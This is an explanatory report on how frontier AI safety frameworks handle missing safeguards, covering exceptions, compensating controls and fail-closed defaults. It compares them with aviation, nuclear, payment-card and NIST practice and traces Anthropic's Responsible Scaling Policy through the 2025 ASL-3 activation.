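# Exceptions, compensating controls and fail-closed deployment in frontier AI safety frameworks

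## Capability thresholds, required safeguards and kinds of exception

Frontier AI safety frameworks are policies in which developers of the most capable AI models describe how they will assess severe risks and what protections they will apply. The risks are mainly help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, large cyberattacks, and AI systems that act outside human control or greatly speed up AI research. Anthropic published the first such policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish such policies. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that works on AI evaluations. The policies began as voluntary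 documents, but legislators in California, New York and the European Union have since built on them, as GovAI observed in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

The safeguards a framework requires are sometimes not ready on time. A classifier (a second model that screens requests and answers) may miss too many attacks, security work may run late, or a protection may block researchers with a good reason to ask. The developer then has to decide whether to delay the model. If the developer goes ahead, someone has to give permission, choose what will replace the missing safeguard, and decide how long the arrangement lasts.

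### The if-then commitment

Most frameworks rest on conditional promises, which the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) calls "if-then commitments", a term it credits to another paper. In their general form, if a model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or development if necessary to ensure that they are.

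The primer's worked example concerns weapons of mass destruction. A model reaches the threshold if its step-by-step advice could give a malicious person a substantial chance (for instance, above 10 percent) of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. This hypothetical person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise. Once a model reaches the threshold, the developer may deploy it only if a determined user would reliably fail to extract such advice, and may store it only if terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain the model weights, the files that make up the trained model. A developer that cannot meet these conditions should neither deploy nor even store the model.

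Real thresholds are worded similarly. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology, as METR quotes it, is meaningful help to a novice in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model at "High" until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. At the higher "Critical" threshold, safeguards must also cover development. In 2024 the Carnegie Endowment judged that even the best models fell short of its example threshold. In August 2026 OpenAI reported, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, preliminary evidence that its Astra model might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

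Part of the appeal of a conditional commitment is political. People who expect dangerous capabilities soon and people who think they will never arrive can agree to the same commitment, since it requires little of the sceptics beyond testing. But this approach suits some risks poorly. The Carnegie Endowment excludes harms that build up over many small incidents, and concedes that testers will probably never be able to completely rule out that a model has the capability in question.

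A capability is still only a stand-in for what developers want to limit, which is the risk of harm. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, explains the choice in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) by comparing several types of threshold:

- Compute thresholds count the computation that went into training. They are easy to measure, but better algorithms can produce a dangerous model with less compute, so the Forum recommends them only as a first filter.
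- Risk thresholds limit the probability and size of harm directly. Aviation regulators can set a maximum probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour because they have data and understand how aircraft fail. AI developers have no comparable record.
- Capability thresholds describe what a model can do. Developers can test for this more easily than they can estimate risk, and it tracks danger more closely than compute does.
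- Outcome thresholds start from an intolerable event and ask whether the model would uniquely enable a scenario leading to it. Meta has taken this approach.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a risk threshold, in which a yearly probability of one in ten million or more of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths is unacceptable. Nobody can yet measure an AI model against such a figure with confidence, which is the main argument for using capability thresholds instead.

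The drawback of this compromise is that a capability result leaves out who will have access to the model and what other obstacles a user would face in obtaining a weapon. In many cases, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, frameworks do not explicitly link capabilities to real-world impact. Developers therefore work in two stages, which the Frontier Model Forum describes in its report on mitigations. They first test whether the model crosses a capability threshold. If it does, they apply safeguards and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable in the planned deployment. This judgement gives them much of their freedom to depart from a listed safeguard.

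### The parts of a complete commitment

A commitment that outsiders could check needs six parts: a threshold, a test, a required safeguard, a deadline, a decision-maker, and a default that applies if the safeguard is not ready.

The threshold and the test are separate because nobody can run a direct test, which would mean asking novices to build a weapon. Developers instead use easier tasks, such as questions on laboratory work, and reason that a model that fails these would also fail the real task. A pass is harder to interpret because the real task is more difficult, so some developers act before a model reaches the threshold. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) includes "alert thresholds" slightly below its critical levels so that a model does not cross a critical level unnoticed between assessments.

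The most exact proposal for specifying required safeguards pairs two measurements. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) calls them the key risk indicator, a proxy for the level of risk, and the key control indicator, a proxy for how well the mitigations work. Once a model reaches a set value on the risk indicator, the safeguards must reach a set value on the control indicator, and the developer should pause if they cannot. Stelling, Murray and colleagues found that companies tend to promise to develop mitigations and seldom specify them beforehand.

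A safeguard may be due before public release, before further training, or before the developer stores the weights at all, so a company can meet one deadline and miss another.

According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, its Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, assesses residual risk and makes recommendations. The chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision. Across the industry, Stelling and colleagues often could not tell who made the final decision or held a veto.

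Written policies commonly set a default for when required safeguards are missing. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve policies and conditions for halting development in eight. Under the policy of G42, a company based in Abu Dhabi, the company must restrict deployment if it cannot reach the necessary deployment safeguards and pause further capability development if it cannot reach the necessary security. Other defaults are less binding, and Stelling and colleagues found that most companies qualify significant steps, such as a pause, with phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate".

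The median framework scored 18 percent overall on 65 weighted criteria drawn largely from older high-risk industries. The best, Anthropic's, scored 34 percent. A company that adopted every leading practice already in use among its peers would have scored 54 percent. These figures describe written commitments at the end of 2025, and a company may do more or less than it has written down. Anthropic and Google have both revised their frameworks since.

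### Six ways of departing from a requirement

A developer that cannot or does not want to meet a requirement can proceed in at least six ways, only one of which is an exception in the strict sense.

A written exception excuses one case from a rule without changing the rule. A complete one states the requirement being waived, the reason, who approved it and when it ends. The current Anthropic and Google policies contain no procedure for granting such exceptions. The closest provision in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) applies after the fact. The company commits to keep its practices in line with what its periodic Risk Reports describe, or to track and report noteworthy deviations.

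With an interim substitute, the developer temporarily replaces the missing safeguard with a compensating control, a different measure that is supposed to give comparable protection. In the passage METR reproduces, Anthropic's May 2025 policy let the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve interim measures that gave "the same level of assurance" as the required standard but were quicker or simpler to implement, such as blocking some of the model's responses. Someone therefore has to show that two different measures protect equally well, which is difficult.

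An exemption for vetted users lifts a safeguard only for them. Anthropic's listed protections include access controls for trusted users who are exempt from its classifiers. Under a related provision, Google may skip the capability assessment for a low-risk external deployment, such as one to a few trusted testers, if the responsible governance function finds the residual risk acceptable.

Under a marginal-risk adjustment, a developer judges its model by the danger it adds, and argues that this is small because other companies' models already pose the same danger. Google counts the capabilities and mitigations of other public models among the factors in its risk assessment. Anthropic gives the fullest defence, arguing that if one company paused while others continued without strong mitigations, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose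 influence and the ability to do safety research. Stelling and colleagues object that comparison with competitors could let standards weaken collectively. Each company can point to the others, and the total risk may grow even though each addition looks small. Anthropic's answer is partly to require that its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent oversight body, both approve the Risk Report when the argument plays a major role in a decision to proceed. An "escape clause" of the type the Carnegie Endowment discusses would go further and let a developer stop following its commitments altogether if a rival not bound by them came close to building a more capable model.

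The remaining two kinds of exception are an amendment, which changes the rule for every later case, and a narrow reading, which keeps the wording but treats the case at hand as outside it. They can have the same practical effect. In May 2025 Anthropic amended its policy so that one of its security standards no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders, and it published the change with its reasons. If the company had reached the same result by interpretation, outsiders might never have learned of it, because its Responsible Scaling Officer can make judgement calls on how the policy applies, with no general duty to publish them.

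| Departure | What happens to the requirement | Public record |
|---|---|---|
| Written exception | Stays in force, with one case excused | Only where the developer has promised one; Anthropic reports noteworthy deviations afterwards |
| Interim substitute | Stays in force while another measure stands in | Not automatic; approval can remain internal |
| Exemption for vetted users | Applies to everyone outside the group | The policy shows that exemptions exist, but not who holds them |
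| Marginal-risk adjustment | Stays in force, but competitors' conduct affects what counts as acceptable | Yes at Anthropic, in Risk Reports with possible redactions; no publication duty in Google's framework |
| Amendment | Changes for all later cases | Yes, if the developer publishes the new version and a change log |
| Narrow reading | Keeps its wording but does not apply | Usually none |

Stelling and colleagues point out that without a change log that gives reasons, outside observers cannot easily tell whether an amendment is a sensible adaptation or a weakened promise.

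### Residual risk and the safety case

Whichever route a developer takes, some risk remains after all the safeguards have taken effect. This is called residual risk, and the risk owner is the named person or body that accepts it and answers for it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, frameworks commonly call for a residual risk analysis or a safety case once mitigations are in place.

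A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The British nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), and engineers are supposed to maintain the document from early development until they retire the system. Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four components: the objectives the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which the conclusion holds. The developer starts from the assumption that the system is unsafe and has to argue otherwise. A list of completed tests is not enough, because the developer must also explain why those tests show that the system is safe enough.

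A safety case covers one system, whereas a framework covers all of a company's frontier models. It also has to justify the framework by explaining why a model that complies with it would be safe enough. A safety case is therefore well suited to arguing that a compensating control is adequate. Critics of safety cases in other industries argue that they can create false assurance, since a sound one is hard to write and review. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence of how well safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective.

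The scope component matters most when a safeguard fails. If a developer has argued that a model is safe with a certain classifier running, that argument does not cover the model when the classifier is not running.

### Two senses of fail-closed

A fail-closed arrangement stops access or activity when a safeguard fails, evidence is missing or an approval lapses, whereas a fail-open arrangement lets it continue. In AI deployment, "fail-closed" can describe a decision or a machine.

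The decision default determines what happens when nobody has approved deployment. Google has a fail-closed rule for models that reach one of its misuse thresholds. It deploys them externally "only after" the governance function finds the residual risk acceptable, so a model is not released if that function has not responded or the assessment is unfinished. The rule applies to the launch. Afterwards, Google may update its assessments in response to incidents, and it submits material changes to a safety case for review, but it does not commit to suspending the service during that review.

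The technical default determines what happens when a safeguard breaks while the system is running. If the classifier that screens requests stops responding, a fail-open system lets requests reach the model unscreened, while a fail-closed system refuses them, including harmless ones, until the classifier is back. A compromise is to send the affected requests to a less capable model.

A company's rules for approving releases and its technical safeguards can have different defaults. It may require strict approval before launch but run a classifier that lets traffic through when it crashes, or it may have excellent automatic shut-offs but no clear rule about who must approve a release.

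Public frameworks seldom use the terms "exception expiry" or "fail-closed", and Anthropic's policy of July 2026 and Google's framework of April 2026 use neither. A reader has to look for equivalent provisions. Approval clauses with "only after" or "until" can set a fail-closed default for decisions, and promises to block responses or withdraw a model come closest to a technical one. The nearest equivalent to expiry is a review cycle. Anthropic commits to a Risk Report every three to six months, and Google to a review of its framework at least once a year. A review cycle is weaker than an expiry date, because a permission without an end date stays in force if the review is late.

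## How aviation, nuclear power and computer security write exceptions that expire

Some older industries write an exception's end date into the permission. Regulators approve in advance the terms on which airlines may fly with certain equipment broken and nuclear plants may run while a safety system is under repair. Businesses that handle payment cards need an outside assessor or a similar reviewer to accept a substitute for a missing control. In US government agencies, a senior official accepts the risk of running an imperfect computer system and is accountable for it.

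### The minimum equipment list

An aircraft with a broken instrument is normally not airworthy, so an airline may not fly it. US rules make an exception for items on the airline's minimum equipment list, which sets out what may be out of order, for how long and under what conditions. The Federal Aviation Administration explains in its guidance circular *Development and Use of an Operator’s MEL, NEF Program, and CDL* (2023) that not every flight needs every item. An aircraft that stays out of icing conditions can do without its de-icing equipment, and one that flies only by day may not need a landing light. Any item that affects airworthiness and is not on the list must work, so if an item left off by mistake breaks, the aircraft is grounded.

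For each aircraft type, a board of specialists and FAA inspectors develops a master list from the manufacturer's proposal. Each airline then writes its own list, which may be stricter than the master list but not looser, and an FAA inspector approves it. Staff who find a fault at the gate therefore look the item up in the airline's list instead of negotiating an exception.

Most of the argument takes place earlier, when someone proposes a new item for the list. The proposer has to explain what will take over the item's function, how much work this adds for the crew, and how the aircraft would perform in an emergency. The proposer also has to assume that the item is already broken and identify "the next most critical failure".

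Procedures and limits on the flight compensate for the broken part. The letter M on the list marks a maintenance procedure that staff must complete before the aircraft flies, such as locking a valve shut. The letter O marks an operating procedure, usually for the crew. For instance, if the satellite navigation unit is out, the flight plan may have to follow established airways. If the distance-measuring equipment has failed, the aircraft may have to stay below about 24,000 feet. The FAA does not let inspectors approve a list that only refers to "alternate procedures". The airline has to write the procedures down. This is stricter than the "as appropriate" wording common in AI frameworks.

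Each item has a repair category. The airline must repair category B items within 3 days, category C within 10 and category D within 120, not counting the day the fault was recorded. Each category A item has its own limit. The airline may grant itself one extension for a category B or C item, no longer than the original interval, and should notify the FAA within 24 hours. The FAA can withdraw this privilege from an airline that abuses it. Any further extension, and any extension for a category A or D item, needs the FAA's approval. When the time runs out, the aircraft may not fly until the airline has made the repair.

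A broken component in one system may also matter more when another system is already impaired. Supervisors therefore have to review how many deferred repairs each aircraft has, why each one is late and when they expect it to be finished.

The permission applies only until the pilot increases power for takeoff. If something breaks in the air, the crew follows the flight manual and its checklists, and the airline deals with the fault before the next takeoff. The scheme is fail-closed for starting a flight but does not require a flight already in the air to stop.

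### Exposure time

A broken part often has a backup, and the exception is tolerable as long as the backup works. If the backup fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance that it fails within t hours is 1 − e^(−λt), which is approximately λt when λt is small.

Suppose that the backup fails on average once in 100,000 hours, a rate of 0.00001 per hour. Over 100 hours the chance of failure is 0.00001 × 100, or 0.1 percent. Over 1,000 hours it is about 1 percent. At the same invented rate, and assuming that the backup is in use around the clock, the aviation limits and some longer periods compare as follows:

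| Length of the exception | Hours | Chance that the backup fails |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 72 | 0.07% |
| 10 days | 240 | 0.24% |
| 120 days | 2,880 | 2.8% |
| 1 year | 8,760 | 8.4% |
| 10 years | 87,600 | 58% |

A long interval therefore makes sense only where losing the backup as well would do little harm. The table also shows that repeated renewal is dangerous, because one extension of equal length doubles the exposure. Each further renewal looks as harmless as the first, but the total chance of failure keeps rising. This is a good reason to require someone more senior, or someone outside the company, to approve a second extension.

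The calculation assumes that the two parts fail independently. If the same maintenance error has damaged both, the backup may fail at once, and a short time limit gives much less protection.

### Limiting conditions for operation

A US nuclear plant operates under technical specifications, which the operator derives from its safety analysis. Once the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) approves them, they become an attachment to the operating licence, according to NRC training material. The specifications include limiting conditions for operation. The eCFR's *Technical specifications*, the federal rule on what the specifications must contain, defines these conditions as the lowest levels of equipment function or performance required for safe operation. If a reactor no longer meets one of these conditions, the operator must shut the reactor down or take a remedial action that the specifications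 already permit.

The time limits protect redundancy. Plants have duplicate safety equipment so that a single failure cannot disable a safety function. The NRC explained in 1980 that when a plant loses this redundancy, through a breakdown or for maintenance, the operator has a specified time to act and bring the plant to a safe condition. During that time, the remaining equipment and any immediate steps the specifications prescribe protect the plant.

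One of the NRC's standard specifications covers a signal that isolates part of the plant. If two channels are out of order, operators first trip or bypass the affected channel and then have 48 hours to restore one of the two. If they miss the deadline, they must bring the plant to an operating mode in which the requirement no longer applies.

A general clause covers situations for which no specific action exists. According to the NRC, a plant running at power then has 37 hours to reach cold shutdown, so the fail-closed response is orderly. Operators may call off the shutdown if they repair the equipment, or if a permitted action applies and its time has not run out. That time counts from the start of the fault, so they cannot gain extra days by starting a shutdown and abandoning it.

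An operator that wants a longer repair time as a standing rule needs a licence amendment. The NRC staff once prepared a model application to extend the limit from 72 hours to seven days for one train of a containment spray system, which cools the reactor building after an accident. By the exposure calculation, this makes a second failure during a full-length repair about 2.3 times as likely. Because the change needs an amendment, the regulator has to judge whether that increase is acceptable.

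Safety limits, which protect the physical barriers against a release of radioactivity, allow no such grace period. If a reactor exceeds one, the operator must shut it down and may not restart it without the NRC's authorisation.

### Compensating controls for payment card data

Computer security rarely has failure rates of this kind, and its standards tend to rely on argument to assess a substitute control. The most detailed tests are in the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), which applies to organisations that handle card data. An organisation may use a compensating control if a legitimate, documented technical or business constraint prevents it from meeting a requirement as written. In *All About INFI*, a presentation from the council, O’Connor and Bloomfield ruled out two common excuses, customer convenience and poor planning.

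The substitute must meet the intent and rigour of the original requirement, provide a similar level of defence, and address any additional risk from not meeting that requirement. It must also go "above and beyond" the rest of the standard, so an organisation cannot count a control that is already required for the same item.

In the council's example, administrators' passwords travel over a network without encryption. The organisation cannot compensate with complex passwords and a lockout after failed attempts, because the standard already requires both and neither prevents someone from intercepting a password. If a supplier has not yet released a security update, however, the organisation may be able to compensate by separating the vulnerable machine from the rest of the network, restricting which devices can reach it, and monitoring all traffic to it for intrusions.

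An organisation also cannot use a compensating control retroactively, for example to make up for a required check it skipped two quarters ago.

The organisation records its case on a worksheet with six headings: the constraint, the substitute, the objective, the additional risk, the testing of the substitute, and its maintenance. The worksheet has no line for an end date or the person who accepts the remaining risk. Instead, an assessor examines the substitute at each annual assessment. The council stressed in *PCI SSC Publishes New Guidance on Compensating Controls and the Customized Approach* (June 2026) that an assessor who helped design or implement a control may not assess it.

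If the substitute no longer passes, the organisation no longer meets the original requirement, and whoever manages its compliance programme, usually a bank or a card brand, decides the consequences. A substitute that passes can continue for another year. Nothing on the worksheet commits the organisation to ever meeting the original requirement, so a temporary workaround can become permanent.

The standard treats an organisation that cannot meet a requirement differently from one that prefers another method. An organisation that prefers another method may use a "customised approach", for which it has to analyse the risk, test its own control and show that the control achieves the stated objective. The same distinction would be useful for AI safeguards, where a developer whose classifier is late should have to prove something different from a developer that thinks it has found a better safeguard.

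### Authorisation and remediation plans at NIST

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology wrote *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018) for federal agencies and others that choose to use it. Its central feature is a risk owner, a senior manager called the authorising official, who decides whether a system's risk is acceptable before the system operates. Only that official can accept the risk, and they cannot delegate the decision.

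The official receives the security and privacy plans, the assessors' reports, and a plan of action and milestones. The plan of action lists the weaknesses, the tasks and resources needed to fix them, and the scheduled completion dates. The people who run the system may add a rebuttal to the assessors' findings but cannot change them. Compensating controls appear in the security plans, so the official can see which protections are substitutes.

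The official then authorises the system or refuses. An authorisation comes with conditions and usually a termination date, after which the system needs a new decision to keep operating. Under NIST's framework, an agency may drop the date if it monitors the system well enough to support continuous authorisation decisions. The official must then review the risk at a set frequency and can require further measures or withdraw the authorisation.

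This alternative is easier to run than a hard expiry date, but it depends on the official carrying out the reviews. The remediation plan is also a weak point, because it need not list a deficiency that the official accepts as residual risk. The deficiency stays in the assessment reports and the agency has to monitor it, but it no longer has a repair date.

Only the aviation and nuclear schemes combine a fixed repair time with a prescribed stop:

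| Scheme | Who permits the exception | What stands in for the missing protection | Time limit | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum equipment list | The FAA approves the list; the airline applies it | Maintenance and operating procedures, limits on the flight | 3, 10 or 120 days, or a limit specific to the item | The aircraft stays on the ground |
| Limiting conditions for operation | The NRC approves the terms; the plant operator applies them | Remaining equipment and prescribed actions | Specific to the item, often hours or days | The reactor shuts down |
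| PCI DSS compensating control | An assessor validates the organisation's proposal | A control beyond those already required | None, but a new evaluation every year | If the control fails, the requirement is unmet |
| NIST authorisation | A senior official of the organisation | Compensating controls and a dated repair plan | A termination date or a review frequency | The system needs a new decision |

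### Fail-safe defaults

The idea of stopping by default entered computer security through a 1975 paper by Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder. One of their eight design principles is "fail-safe defaults", which they credit to a suggestion by E. Glaser in 1965. Under this principle, a system should deny access by default and identify the conditions under which to permit it.

Their main argument is that some faults are easier to notice than others. If a system allows only what is explicitly permitted, a fault tends to shut out a legitimate user, who soon complains. If a system lists what is forbidden and allows everything else, a fault tends to let someone in, and nobody may notice in normal use. Similarly, if an AI model's classifier blocks everything, users will complain within minutes, but if it silently stops blocking, there may be no complaints.

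Another of their principles, "complete mediation", is that a system should check authority at every access. They were suspicious of designs that save time by remembering an earlier answer. If a system checks an approval once and stores the result, access can continue after the approval has expired, so an expiry date on paper is not enough. Saltzer and Schroeder also saw that it is hard to revoke access while someone is using it. Letting the user finish may be unacceptable, but cutting the user off may cause severe disruption. Aviation handles this problem by applying the list before takeoff and leaving decisions during the flight to the crew.

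Saltzer and Schroeder described their principles as warnings, not absolute rules. Applying them takes some judgement, as an emergency exit shows. Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles* uses this example to illustrate fail-safe defaults. People outside the shop can't open the door, but people inside can open it in an emergency. If it locked in both directions when something went wrong, it would keep thieves out but trap customers in a fire.

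### When stopping is dangerous

In February 1982 a reactor at the McGuire nuclear plant lost its high-pressure injection of cooling water. The plant's specifications called for a fairly rapid shutdown, but a shutdown can disturb a plant and create a need for the equipment that is out of order. The NRC's *Issue 59* sets out a calculation of whether it could be safer to keep the reactor running.

The example is a different type of reactor with two emergency cooling systems out of order. The danger is also losing feedwater, the plant's normal water supply. In the analysis, a shutdown has a 0.0025 chance of causing this. At power, feedwater fails about 0.58 times a year, so the chance of losing it in a day is 0.58 × 1/365, or about 0.0016. Running for one more day is therefore safer than shutting down immediately. Over two days the chance rises to about 0.0032, and shutting down is safer. On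 these figures, the two risks are equal after roughly 1.6 days.

The estimated frequency of a core melt follows the same pattern, at 3.5 per million reactor-years for the rapid shutdown, 2.2 for one day at power and 4.3 for two days. The NRC then divided the estimates by 30 because it considered the underlying accident study too pessimistic, but this does not affect the comparison. It also warned that the results depended heavily on the assumed feedwater figures, for which it had little data.

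The agency did not set a new time limit. It relied mainly on a rule that lets operators depart from their specifications in an emergency, and it declined to write detailed guidance on when they may do so because that would have defeated the purpose of a flexible rule. The drawback is that the operator decides both what counts as an emergency and how to respond. The federal rule on technical specifications addresses the problem more directly for fuel reprocessing plants. An operator who exceeds a safety limit must take the specified corrective action or shut down the affected process, unless doing so would further reduce the safety margin.

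### What carries over poorly to AI

Three features of the older schemes are largely missing for frontier models. The first is a known failure rate. AI safeguards lack a long operating history, and they face people who are trying to defeat them. An attacker who finds a way past a classifier can use it repeatedly and share it, so the chance of failure may jump within a day instead of building up steadily. Two safeguards may also miss the same attack, which would undermine the assumption that the backup fails independently. A time limit is still worth having because it gives attackers less time to find and exploit a weakness, but nobody can calculate the right number of days from λ × t.

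AI developers also lack an obvious safe state. An aircraft can stay on the ground, and a reactor has a defined shutdown mode, even if reaching it carries some risk. Withdrawing a model from customers ends misuse through that service, but someone could still steal the weights, and the developer's own staff may still be using the model. If the company has already published the weights, it cannot recall the copies. Stopping may also cause problems, for example if a model is halfway through changing a customer's software. A fail-closed rule for AI therefore has to specify whether it stops public access, internal use, further training or all of these.

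The last difference is that outside regulators, the FAA and the NRC, approve the terms of an exception before anyone needs it, and they have no product to launch. Frontier developers write their own frameworks and make the final decision themselves. This is closest to the NIST model, in which the risk owner belongs to the organisation that wants to run the system. The NIST model at least gives the decision to a single official who cannot delegate it. That official still has a conflict of interest, which is a reason to borrow the independent assessor from the payment card scheme as well.

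### Questions for an exception

The older schemes suggest a set of questions that could also serve as the headings of an exception record for an AI model:

- Which requirement is the developer unable to meet, for which model and which users, and what prevents it from complying?
- What replaces the missing safeguard, and does the replacement add anything to the protections that the developer already owed?
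- Who tested the replacement, and did that person help to build it?
- Which other safeguards are weak or missing at the same time, and what would happen if the next one failed?
- Who accepted the residual risk, and could that person realistically have refused?
- When did the clock start, when does the permission end, and who may extend it?
- By what date will the developer restore the original safeguard, and who is responsible for the work?
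- What stops when the permission expires, does this happen without a further decision, and is stopping safe?

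## Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2025 and the ASL-3 safeguards

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, left little room for exceptions. If a safeguard was not ready, the company would stop training or hold back the model. In October 2024, Anthropic added a provision that let it proceed with temporary substitutes for missing safeguards. In May 2025, it applied its stricter safeguards for the first time, to its new model Claude Opus 4. Eight days earlier, it had narrowed one of the requirements for those safeguards.

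### AI Safety Levels and the promise to pause

Anthropic (2023) loosely modelled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous pathogens. The levels deal with catastrophic risk, meaning harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars that a model directly causes:

- ASL-1 is for models that obviously pose no such risk, such as a chess program.
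- ASL-2 is for models with early signs of dangerous abilities that are still too unreliable to be useful in practice. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at this level.
- ASL-3 is for models that substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or that show early signs of being able to replicate themselves without human help.
- ASL-4 and above had no definition yet. Anthropic promised to define the warning signs for ASL-4 before it first trained an ASL-3 model.

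Anthropic's policy required ASL-3 security against theft of the model weights before the company trained an ASL-3 model, because merely possessing one would be a risk. It required ASL-3 protections against misuse before anyone used the model, including Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay deployment "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply" with these requirements. It also committed to managing its finances so that it could afford a pause.

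To get early warning, Anthropic planned to test a model after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that counts better training methods as well as computing power. It designed the tests to trigger below the level of real concern, with a buffer of about sixfold. If a test triggered and the security measures were not ready, the company would pause training and investigate. If the test had been too cautious, Anthropic would write a new one and amend the policy before continuing. If the model was close to the next level, training would wait for the security measures. If the model was already past that level, Anthropic would immediately lock down the weights, and executives would decide whether to delete them.

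The rule was less strict for a model already on the market. If such a model proved more capable than tests had shown, Anthropic would stop deploying it to new customers. In an emergency, it would add the minimum safeguards needed to keep serving existing customers responsibly. Aviation rules are similarly less strict for flights already in the air.

Anthropic also said it could envisage "a substantial loosening" of its own restrictions in an "extreme emergency". Its example was a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that it would probably cause an imminent global catastrophe unless stopped, where AI would help with the defence. Anthropic would loosen the restrictions only in consultation with governments, and would make its case publicly as far as possible.

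Ordinary competition was not a sufficient reason for an exception. Anthropic wrote in a footnote that it could not excuse a catastrophic risk from its own models by pointing to the same risk from other companies' models. The company wanted to avoid a "race to the bottom".

After a year, the company reviewed its compliance and found four small shortfalls, which Anthropic (2026) still lists in its version history. It had finished one round of tests three days late. It had replaced some of the specified autonomy tasks without updating the policy, although one reading of the text required an update. Some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and the tests in one domain were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer. Anthropic judged that none of this posed more than minimal risk. In three of the four cases, it responded to these unplanned exceptions partly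 by amending the policy, for instance by extending the interval between tests from three months to six.

### Interim measures, stronger restrictions and limits on training

Version 2.0 (October 2024) redefined an AI Safety Level as a set of safeguards, and separate capability thresholds determined when a model needed them. A model needed the ASL-3 safeguards if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain, and then use, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

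Anthropic also replaced many specific measures with required outcomes. Its deployed models had to be robust to persistent attempts at misuse, and its security had to protect the weights against most attackers. If a classifier is late, a company that promised that particular classifier needs an exception, but one that promised an outcome can look for another way to achieve it. But it is harder for outsiders to check whether a system is "robust" than whether it has a classifier.

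Versions 2.0 and 2.2 contain the same provisions for a model that needs ASL-3 safeguards before they are ready:

| Provision | For a deployed model | For the weights and training | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim measures | Block some responses, use a less capable model for one subject, or make monitoring more sensitive | Keep the weights on an isolated network used for nothing else | When the ASL-3 safeguards are in place |
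| Stronger restrictions | Withdraw the model and substitute one below the threshold | Delete the weights | The model may return once it can meet the ASL-3 Deployment Standard |
| Limits on training | None | Train no model of equal or greater capability | When the ASL-3 Security Standard is in place and Anthropic has established that it is sufficient |

The interim measures were compensating controls, so they had to provide the same assurance as the full standard. Some of the examples meet this test more easily than others. A model that gives no answers about dangerous biology gives attackers no help with it, although harmless users lose those answers too. More sensitive monitoring is harder to defend as an equal substitute, because it may catch an attacker only after the model has answered. The isolated network is barely a substitute, because it has to meet the ASL-3 standard itself. Anthropic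 would be meeting the requirement in one small part of its systems while the rest caught up.

The clause is stricter than the payment card rules about the level of protection but looser about the procedure. Anthropic did not require a written account of why the original safeguard was late, or an independent test of the substitute. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve the measure without the agreement of the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust, though they had to share their plan with both. If several substitutes met the safety criteria, the company would choose the one that changed least for customers.

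The interim measures had no end date. They applied "until the ASL-3 Required Safeguards are in place", which could be weeks or years. Anthropic promised to review and re-approve the full safeguards at least once a year, but made no similar promise for the interim measures. It should have, because measures that nobody expected to keep are more likely to need checking.

If interim measures could not adequately reduce the risk, Anthropic would move to the stronger restrictions. Its commitment to delete the weights went further than in 2023, when executives would only have considered doing so. But the company set no deadline for abandoning interim measures, promising only to act promptly, and said that stronger restrictions "should rarely be necessary".

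The limits on training come last in the list, but they applied from the start, whether or not the other steps had failed. Once a model needed ASL-3 security, an interim security measure could let Anthropic keep that model, but Anthropic had to meet the full security standard before it could train an equally or more capable one. Because Anthropic's business depends on its next model, this may have been a stronger incentive to finish the security work than any expiry date. That incentive did not extend to late protections against misuse, because meeting the security standard was enough for training to continue.

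### Why Anthropic activated ASL-3 without a firm finding

In early 2025 Anthropic concluded that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was far enough below the weapons threshold to need only ASL-2 safeguards, but the model had improved on some proxy tasks for biological weapons work. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company then decided to give its next most advanced model stronger safeguards even if it had not established that the model needed them. It wanted the safeguards ready before they might be needed, and it expected to improve them with use.

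That model was Claude Opus 4, which clearly outperformed its predecessor on some of the proxy tasks, including acquiring viruses. Some outside testers reported that it behaved differently in kind from any model they had tested before. Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model from the same generation, improved more modestly and did not approach the threshold. Anthropic had still not determined whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, and pointed out that such decisions take longer as models get closer to one. It did rule out the need for the stricter ASL-4 safeguards.

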